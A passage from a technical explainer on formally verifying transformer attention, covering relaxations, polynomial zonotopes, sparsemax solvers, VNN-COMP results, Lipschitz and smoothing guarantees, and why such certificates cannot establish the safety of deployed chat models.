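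GPT-2's activation function, the GELU, is curved, so splitting its input range doesn't eliminate the relaxation error either. On four-layer feedforward GELU networks, splitting raised the number of verified images from 44 to 82 out of 100 when each layer had 100 neurons, but only from 27 to 39 when each had 500.

The three MNIST attention networks of Wei and colleagues show a similar decline. At a radius of 0.02, splitting raised the number of verified images, out of 500, from 444 to 450 on the small network, from 388 to 455 on the medium one and from 176 to 232 on the large one. Another 250 images remained undecided on the large network.

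The largest transformers in these tests have two layers. Splitting can run out of time even on smaller models, as it did on some of the attention blocks that Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested.

### Splitting the scores of a GPT-2 head

For a single head, a verifier can split the score intervals and solve the conic relaxation separately for each case. Narrower intervals bring the chord closer to the exponential and limit how far the attention weights can vary. The highest bound over all the cases is the certificate.

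Ataei reports that, on heads of GPT-2 small, 24 solves per head narrowed the median gap between the certified bound and the best attained value from 0.087 to 0.020. In his main test, the median time for one solve with five keys was 22 seconds, so 24 solves would take about nine minutes at that rate.

Whether further splitting can close the rest of the gap depends on the query. Of the three terms in Ataei's error bound, the chord's error and the covariance of weight and value shrink as the intervals narrow. The covariance of query and key doesn't, because it depends only on how far the two tokens can move. Many pairs of tokens can produce a score inside even a very narrow interval, and the relaxation can still mix those pairs.

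When the query is fixed, its covariance with the key is zero, so repeated splitting closes the gap, although an exact algorithm already exists for that case. If the query moves, the verifier would also have to split the sets in which the tokens move, which have 768 coordinates per token in GPT-2. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves that the problem is NP-hard over boxes, so no rule for choosing splits can be fast on every head unless P = NP.

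### Polynomial zonotopes

A *polynomial zonotope* extends an ordinary one by allowing powers and products of the shared symbols, such as e₁² or e₁e₂. For example, the pairs (e₁, e₁²) with e₁ in [−1, 1] form a polynomial zonotope that is an arc of a parabola and so isn't convex.

Polynomial zonotopes can multiply a query by a key without relaxation, because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. Let x = e₁, where e₁ ranges over [−1, 1]. Suppose one part of a network computes x², another computes x² − x, and a later layer subtracts the second from the first. With polynomial zonotopes the squares cancel, which leaves e₁ and the exact range [−1, 1]. An ordinary zonotope replaces each square with ½ plus half of a new symbol. The two new symbols don't cancel, so the range comes out as [−2, 2].

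An exact representation doesn't make the range easy to compute. For e₁² − e₁, bounding the two terms separately gives the same loose minimum of −1 as an ordinary zonotope. A tighter bound requires minimising a polynomial over a box, which can be as hard as the original problem. The scores in Ataei's hardness proof are quadratic polynomials over boxes, so a polynomial zonotope represents them exactly, but finding their maximum is NP-hard. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for dynamical systems. It calls a set operation exact if the operation adds no error of its own, which doesn't mean that the result is the true reachable set.

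The number of terms also grows quickly, because multiplying a polynomial with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms gives up to h₁h₂ terms. If every coordinate of a GPT-2 token has its own symbol, a query coordinate and a key coordinate can each have 768 linear terms, and their product can have about 590,000. Multiplying two such products gives up to about 350 billion. Verifiers therefore keep the largest terms and merge the rest into independent error symbols, although merging every term would give only interval bounds.

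In *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, Ladner and Althoff point out that later steps, including computing interval bounds, take a lot of computation when the polynomial zonotope is tight. They restructure the set into a simpler one that still encloses the original tightly.

Polynomial zonotopes can enclose the softmax but can't represent it exactly, whatever the degree of their polynomials. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove this in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* for the logistic function σ, which is the softmax for two keys. Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe any polynomial zonotope. If they could also describe the graph of σ, then e^(−x) = (1 − σ(x))/σ(x) would satisfy a polynomial equation in x, which it doesn't.

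The division in layer normalisation is difficult for a different reason. The standard deviation and its reciprocal multiply to 1, so they can both be polynomials in the symbols only if both are constant. A *constrained polynomial zonotope* adds polynomial equations that the symbols must satisfy, so an equation such as s · r = 1 could define the reciprocal r of the standard deviation s exactly. Constraints can also make the attention weights add up to one, as in DeepT. In practice, verifiers still enclose the normalisation, because exact constraints would make the ranges even harder to compute.

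### Polynomial zonotopes on pretrained models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied constrained polynomial zonotopes to GPT-2 and to BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model. Most of their tests check whether the same key keeps the largest attention weight for every allowed input. Because the softmax preserves the order of the scores, the verifier can skip it and check the signs of score differences. These differences are quadratic polynomials if no normalisation comes before the first attention layer. On a small synthetic model, the upper bounds on the differences were within 0.5 per cent of the highest values an attack found.

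When Zhang, Huang and colleagues carried the sets through GPT-2 operation by operation, they certified nothing in the second layer. To reach deeper layers, they therefore linearise all the earlier ones around the unperturbed input. For GPT-2 small, they keep 128 of the 6,144 input directions and add one remainder per token to cover everything else. The set that enters the later layer is an ordinary zonotope again, and its remainder has to account for any curvature from the earlier layers.

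In the table, every coordinate of every token can change by up to the radius. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The percentages are the share of cases in which the top key stays the same. The "Attack" column gives the share in which random sampling and attacks found no change in the top key.

| Model and layer | Radius | Polynomial zonotope | Attack | CROWN | Intervals | Seconds per input |
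|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 5 |
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 2,700 |

Of the polynomial-zonotope results, only the one for the first layer is strictly a certificate. For the second layers, the size of the remainder is estimated from sampled inputs and multiplied by a safety factor, but samples can miss the worst case. The paper calls all its certified results sound and reports that attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but these tests don't prove soundness. A proven bound on the remainder exists, but on a four-layer synthetic model it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate.

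The same caution applies to the results for whole models. At a radius of 0.002, the method found GPT-2's next-token prediction stable among the 20 most likely tokens in 45 of 50 cases, taking about 18 seconds per case. Against the full vocabulary, it found the prediction stable in 20 of 50.

### A polynomial enclosure for the softmax

Xie and Alanwar replace a curved function with a polynomial and a proven bound on its error over the whole range. A Taylor polynomial, the usual choice, is very accurate near one point but can be inaccurate over a wide range. The logistic function is infinite at the complex numbers πi and −πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only within a distance of π. Chebyshev polynomials approximate the function over the whole range. On [−4, 4], each additional degree eventually cuts the Chebyshev error by about half, whereas the Taylor error grows by about 27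 per cent.

To their knowledge, their softmax enclosure is "the first polynomial softmax transformer", where "transformer" means a rule that maps sets to sets, not the neural architecture. Their claim that existing sound treatments are linear relaxations is too broad, because the bounds of Wei and colleagues are curved, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi solve the softmax exactly over a box of scores.

The narrower claim, to be the first polynomial treatment with shared symbols, is consistent with DeepT, which enclosed the softmax with zonotopes in 2021 but used only linear terms. Work by Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff from 2025 is a closer competitor because, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues, it extended polynomial zonotopes to transformers. Whether the claim to be first holds depends on how that work encloses the softmax. Xie and Alanwar tested their method on control systems and classifiers,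 including one for MNIST digits.

### Exact solvers and sparsemax

A mixed-integer solver can find the exact worst case if it has enough time. Its input is a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. In the quadratic version, these constraints may also contain products of two variables. The solver handles these by splitting the variables' ranges and bounding the product on each piece. Attention scores fit this format, but the exponentials in the softmax don't.

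Liao and colleagues, in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, therefore verified transformers that use *sparsemax* instead. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

p_i = max(s_i − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to one.

For scores of 0.5, 0 and −1, sparsemax has a threshold τ of −0.25 and gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax would give 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so 0–1 variables can encode it exactly. The encoding needs a table of these variables to sort the scores and one more per key to mark which weights are positive.

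Each row of attention weights needs n² + n of these variables, where n is the number of tokens. The model that Liao and colleagues verified has ten tokens and two heads, so its 20 rows need 2,200 of the roughly 2,500 variables in the whole problem. With 100 tokens, two heads would need about two million.

The model also has only one layer, and each head has dimension four. It uses ten time steps of 14 measurements each to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane, and perturbations could change only the last time step. Even so, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds per input on five test inputs, and it reached the one-hour limit on at least one of them.

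Two techniques reduced the average to 223 seconds. One computes a tight interval for each sparsemax weight in advance, by setting its score to one limit and all the other scores to the opposite limit. The other searches for counterexamples in shells around the original input, starting with the nearest shell, because counterexamples often lie close to that input.

In return, the solver gives a definite answer. Liao and colleagues tested five transformers on 20 inputs each at a radius of 0.01, and proved 69 of the 100 cases robust. The other 31 are real failures of the models. Five ordinary feedforward networks of similar size were robust in all 100 cases, although such networks were generally less accurate on this task.

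### Changing the model instead of the verifier

Replacing softmax with sparsemax changes the model to make it easier to verify, and on this task it barely changed accuracy. With one layer, the sparsemax model was 98.31 per cent accurate and the softmax model 97.95 per cent. With two layers, the figures were 98.52 and 98.61 per cent. All four models also leave out the division in layer normalisation, as Shi and colleagues did in 2020, which also made little difference to accuracy. The task is small, so these results don't show how either change would affect a language model.

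Training also affects verification. Shi, Jin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on attacked images because verification would otherwise work only at much smaller radii. This makes the model more robust but doesn't directly tighten the relaxations. Training can also target the verifier's bound, as Gowal and colleagues did in 2018 with interval bounds for image classifiers. For attention, training with interval bounds would start from a much weaker bound, because intervals certify far smaller radii than linear bounds do.

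## What a certificate, or the lack of one, tells the user

A verification run can end in three ways: the verifier proves the property, an attack refutes it, or the result is "unknown".

A proof covers every input in the perturbation set, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is right. In the definition that Liu and colleagues use, the class to defend is the label the transformer gives the unperturbed sentence. If that label is wrong, a proof shows that the model gives the same wrong answer for every input in the set.

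A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that their soundness theorems concern exact real arithmetic, whereas their reported results come from ordinary floating-point code. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Even so, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues counted 62 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). One tool, which samples inputs instead of enclosing them, gave 55 of these answers.

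A refutation is easier to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample, but rounding can still affect the result. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published a second ranking that tolerates an error of one millionth.

"Unknown" is harder to interpret. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that six tools proved one property in an image benchmark, but only two of them proved another. The second property also holds, so the other four tools failed to prove it because of their own limits. A user with only one tool can't make that comparison.

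### One certificate, two different heads

The two attention heads that showed the cost of separating weights from values also show why "unknown" is ambiguous. The largest true output is −0.415 for the key on a segment and −0.385 for the key in a square, but separate ranges give an upper bound of −0.385 for both. Suppose the output has to stay below some limit:

| Limit | Verifier, for either head | Best attack on the segment head | Best attack on the square head |
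|---|---|---|---|
| −0.37 | proved | no violation | no violation |
| −0.40 | unknown | no violation (reaches −0.415) | refuted (reaches −0.385) |
| −0.43 | unknown | refuted (reaches −0.415) | refuted (reaches −0.385) |

At a limit of −0.40, the verifier returns "unknown" both for a head that meets the requirement and for one that violates it, so the user needs a second measurement to tell them apart. For the square head, an attack finds an input that violates the requirement. For the segment head, a failed attack doesn't prove that the requirement holds, but a relaxation that keeps the link between weight and value can.

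The two measurements bracket the true worst case:

certificate ≤ m_min ≤ lowest margin that an attack has found.

For the segment head with a limit of −0.40, the margin is −0.40 minus the output. The certificate gives a lower bound of −0.015 on the worst-case margin, and the attack gives an upper bound of 0.015. A tighter relaxation raises the lower bound, and a stronger attack reduces the upper bound. A positive lower bound would prove that the output stays below the limit, while a negative upper bound would prove that it can exceed the limit.

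Rezazadeh and Davoodi's synthetic tests give such brackets for larger attention rows. The figures below are averages, and each value in the attack column is the certificate plus their reported gap.

| Keys | Certificate with log-sum-exp bounds | Certificate with exact softmax | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.270 | −0.202 | 0.254 |
| 16 | −0.539 | −0.428 | 0.093 |
| 128 | −0.667 | −0.532 | 0.011 |

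The better softmax bound raises the certified lower bound on the margin but doesn't change the upper bound, which comes from attacks. With 128 keys, no sound verifier could have achieved an average certificate above 0.011, because attacks had already found margins that low. Some of the difficulty at that length therefore comes from the cases themselves rather than from loose bounds.

The true robust radius lies between the largest radius a verifier has certified and the smallest radius at which an attack has succeeded.

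### Finding the cause of an "unknown"

It makes sense to begin with an attack, which takes relatively little computation and can end the inquiry, and to leave splitting until last.

1. **Look for an attack.** Follow the gradient of the margin downwards from many starting points. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, for example, used 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points to filter the images for the vision-transformer benchmark that it proposed for VNN-COMP 2025. If the lowest margin found is barely above zero, a longer search is worthwhile before blaming the verifier.

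2. **Inspect the score widths and intermediate bounds.** Run a few thousand inputs from the perturbation set through the model and compare the ranges they produce with the certified ones. The first layer where the certified ranges are much wider is the place to look, since later layers inherit its excess. If the sampled scores move almost as much as their bounds allow, the model itself is sensitive there, as many GPT-2 heads are.

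3. **Swap in a tighter bound for one operation.** Keep everything else fixed and see how much the certificate rises. If the change helps little, restore the old bound and try another operation.

4. **Shrink the radius.** At radius zero, the certificate should equal the margin of the unperturbed input, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the verifier probably has a bug or is analysing a different network. At small radii, a gap that falls to a quarter when the radius halves points to curvature errors. A gap that only halves points to a first-order loss, such as wrapping or a lost dependency.

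5. **Split.** Divide the input set or an internal range, and watch the lowest certificate among the parts. If it rises steadily, more time may complete the proof. If it hardly moves, the split is probably in the wrong place.

Score widths are easiest to judge by their effect on the attention weights. If two scores can each vary by W, the ratio between their weights can vary by a factor of e^(2W). That factor is about 1.2 when W is 0.1, 7.4 when W is 1, and 22,000 when W is 5. At a width of 5, the weight bounds exclude almost nothing.

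Running the verifier with the sampled ranges in place of the certified score ranges, changing nothing else, is also a quick way to check whether a better score bound is worth programming. The result is not a certificate, because sampling may miss extreme scores. But if the margin bound is still well below zero, even exact score ranges would probably not make the proof succeed, and the effort should go into the values or the later layers.

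### How large the verified transformers are

The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 contains two models of about 70,000 parameters each. One has two layers and cuts each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three heads per layer and use batch normalisation, which is easier to verify than layer normalisation. They classify 60 and 62 per cent of unperturbed images correctly.

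Every pixel value may change by up to 1/255, and the verifier has 100 seconds per image. The benchmark leaves out images that a basic CROWN-like method can verify, along with most of those on which an attack succeeds, so the share of cases a tool solves is not its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to the teams' descriptions, only two of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, entered this benchmark.

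Parameter count alone doesn't determine the difficulty of verification. The same competition includes a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. Another benchmark includes an image generator that contains vision transformers, but only five input numbers vary. The two small vision transformers, by contrast, have 3,072 varying inputs.

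The results from 2025 and 2026 extend somewhat further in depth, but usually with fewer varying inputs or a smaller task:

| Test | Model | Task | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2025 | 2 and 3 layers | ten classes of colour images | every pixel value, by 1/255 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 to 6 layers; TinyBERT with 4 | positive or negative reviews | the embedding of one word |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | one attention block | small images | every pixel value, by up to 0.05 |
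| Ataei's conic certificates | one GPT-2 small head at a time | the head's output | token vectors, by up to 2% of their length |

The whole-model results for GPT-2 from constrained polynomial zonotopes are not in the table because they rest on a sampled error estimate.

Liu and colleagues describe six-layer transformers and TinyBERT as widely deployed in practice. That may be fair for compact text classifiers, but chat models are far larger. Developers of the leading commercial systems seldom publish model sizes, but the largest version of Llama 3.1, an older open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. It has more than five million times as many parameters as a VNN-COMP vision transformer and 21 times as many layers as the deepest model that Liu and colleagues tested.

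The length of the input also matters. A head computes a few hundred attention scores for an input of 16 patches and about eight billion at Llama 3.1's full context of 128,000 tokens, even though each token in Llama attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Faster hardware alone won't make up for a difference this large, particularly since bounding even one head tightly is NP-hard in the worst case.

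### What counts as a small change to a text

Although an image with slightly different pixel values is still an image, a word embedding with slightly different coordinates usually doesn't correspond to any word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around an embedding may contain few meaningful words, and that a certificate for it may therefore have limited practical value for language models.

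A proof for the ball covers every word inside it, but the original may be the only one. This was the case in the polynomial-zonotope tests on GPT-2, where the radius was only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A counterexample in the ball may be a point that no text produces, in which case it refutes the property as stated but doesn't show that the model fails on any sentence.

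Listing the allowed substitutions avoids the second problem. The user writes down the replacements for each word, and the property covers only the resulting sentences. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can enclose each word's options in a convex set and certify all the combinations at once, as DeepT did for synonym attacks. The convex set again contains points that don't correspond to any listed word, so if the proof fails, the user still needs to test real substitutions.

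When a certificate covers synonym substitutions, its guarantee depends on the list of synonyms. A listed word may change the meaning of the text, in which case the model's answer should change. An attacker may also use a word that the list omits. Word-for-word replacement also doesn't cover paraphrases with more or fewer words, because these change the number of tokens and so the shape of the computation.

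VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark instead starts from variants of a sentence, made by changing characters, changing words and rephrasing the whole sentence. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a single vector, and the perturbation set is the smallest box that contains these vectors. The variants can differ in length because Sentence-BERT produces a vector of the same size for every sentence.

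One of the two datasets covers users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other medical questions to a chatbot. These are realistic uses, but the verified network is only a classifier with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, the transformer in the pipeline, so a new paraphrase gets the certified answer only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box.

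### Guarantees of other kinds

Lipschitz bounds give up precision for speed while remaining sound. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Standard attention has no such constant over all inputs, because scores are products of token vectors and become more sensitive as the tokens grow. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, therefore bound the movement away from one particular input X. Their method, LoFAST, splits the change in an attention layer into two parts:

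1. Hold the attention weights at their original values and let the tokens move. The output is then linear in the perturbation, and its largest possible movement is exactly ε times the largest singular value of a known matrix.
2. Bound the effect of the changing weights. The softmax never moves further than its scores do, so a bound on the change in the scores also limits the change in the weights. Multiplying this by a bound on the size of the values gives the second part.

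The sum δ limits how far the layer's output can move, and it becomes the perturbation radius for the next layer. After the last layer, the prediction is safe if the original margin exceeds √2·δ, because moving the output vector by δ can change the difference between two of its coordinates by at most √2·δ. The method passes only a distance from layer to layer, so unlike linear bound propagation, it can't use cancellations between directions.

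Havens and colleagues compared LoFAST with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives certified accuracy for Euclidean perturbations.

| Layers | α,β-CROWN, radius 0.02 | LoFAST, radius 0.02 | α,β-CROWN, radius 0.05 | LoFAST, radius 0.05 | Seconds per image (α,β-CROWN / LoFAST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.2% | 29.1% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 6.7 / 0.055 |
| 4 | 42.9% | 28.9% | failed | 11.9% | 13.3 / 0.077 |
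| 5 | 44.7% | 27.6% | failed | 8.3% | 20.4 / 0.094 |

The failures came from numerical overflow, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory with six layers. LoFAST is coarser at the small radius but performs better at the larger one. In a related test on a three-layer model at radius 0.05, running LoFAST first and α,β-CROWN on the remaining images raised certified accuracy from 14.4 to 20.0 per cent and cut the average time from 6.1 to 4.2 seconds. Each method therefore certifies some images that the other misses.

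These radii are small. A Euclidean radius of 0.05 lets one colour value change by 0.05, or all 3,072 by about 0.0009 each. The models also differ from standard vision transformers. Havens and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with a projection, kept the feedforward layers from amplifying distances, and limited the size of the value and output matrices. Limits that were too strict reduced accuracy.

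*Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, runs the network on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common class, without analysing the network's operations. If that class has probability at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, it remains the most likely class for every input within a Euclidean distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.58.

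Because p is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. It also applies to the noisy vote, not the original model, so the user has to deploy the vote. Havens and colleagues note that the method needs a lot of computation, since each certificate takes many runs of the model. On text, adding noise to embeddings certifies another ball of embeddings, which again leaves open how many sentences the ball contains.

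For large language models, Rezazadeh and Davoodi point to methods that give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts. In the simplest version, if a tester draws 1,000 independent prompts and finds no failure, the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This works for a model of any size and for the whole deployed system, but it allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million prompts. It also gives no protection against someone who chooses prompts to cause a failure.

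Rezazadeh and Davoodi also mention Erase-and-Check, which certifies a safety filter placed around the model. The filter checks the prompt and versions of it with some tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. If an attacker has added no more tokens than the procedure can remove, one of these versions is the original harmful request. The guarantee depends on the filter recognising that request, and it covers only the permitted kinds of addition.

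| Method | Inputs covered | Strength of the guarantee | System it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | every input in the perturbation set | certain, apart from rounding and bugs | the model itself |
| LoFAST | every input in a Euclidean ball | certain, apart from rounding and bugs | a model with constrained layers |
| Randomised smoothing | every input in a Euclidean ball | holds with a chosen confidence | the vote over noisy copies |
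| Sampling of prompts | a distribution, on average | holds with a chosen confidence | the whole deployed system |
| Erase-and-Check | prompts with a limited number of added tokens | depends on the filter's accuracy | the filter around the model |

### Claims about deployed models

None of these methods can show that a deployed chat model will never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt. A proof would need a precise definition of a harmful answer. Bollig notes that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one, and a harmful answer is harder to define. Using a second model to judge the answers doesn't solve this, because the proof would then show only that the second model accepts them, including any harmful ones it accepts by mistake.

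The set of inputs is also an obstacle. "Any prompt" includes far more than the neighbourhood of one example, and methods that cover every input in a set need the set to be small or have a simple structure. Sampling can handle a broad range of prompts, but its results hold only on average.

A certificate for one prediction doesn't extend to a whole answer. A chat model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once two inputs in the perturbation set lead to different tokens, the later steps start from different texts, and the verifier has to follow each of them. For an agent that calls tools, the tools' replies also become inputs, so the perturbation set would have to include everything they might return.

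Verifiers are even further from proving that a model is truthful or that it pursues the goals its developers intended. A robustness certificate shows that an output stays the same when the input changes slightly, but a model can consistently repeat a false statement. The certificate also applies only to the weights and arithmetic that the verifier analysed. If the developer fine-tunes the model or stores its weights at lower precision, the deployed network computes a different function, so the proof has to be redone unless it already allowed for the change.
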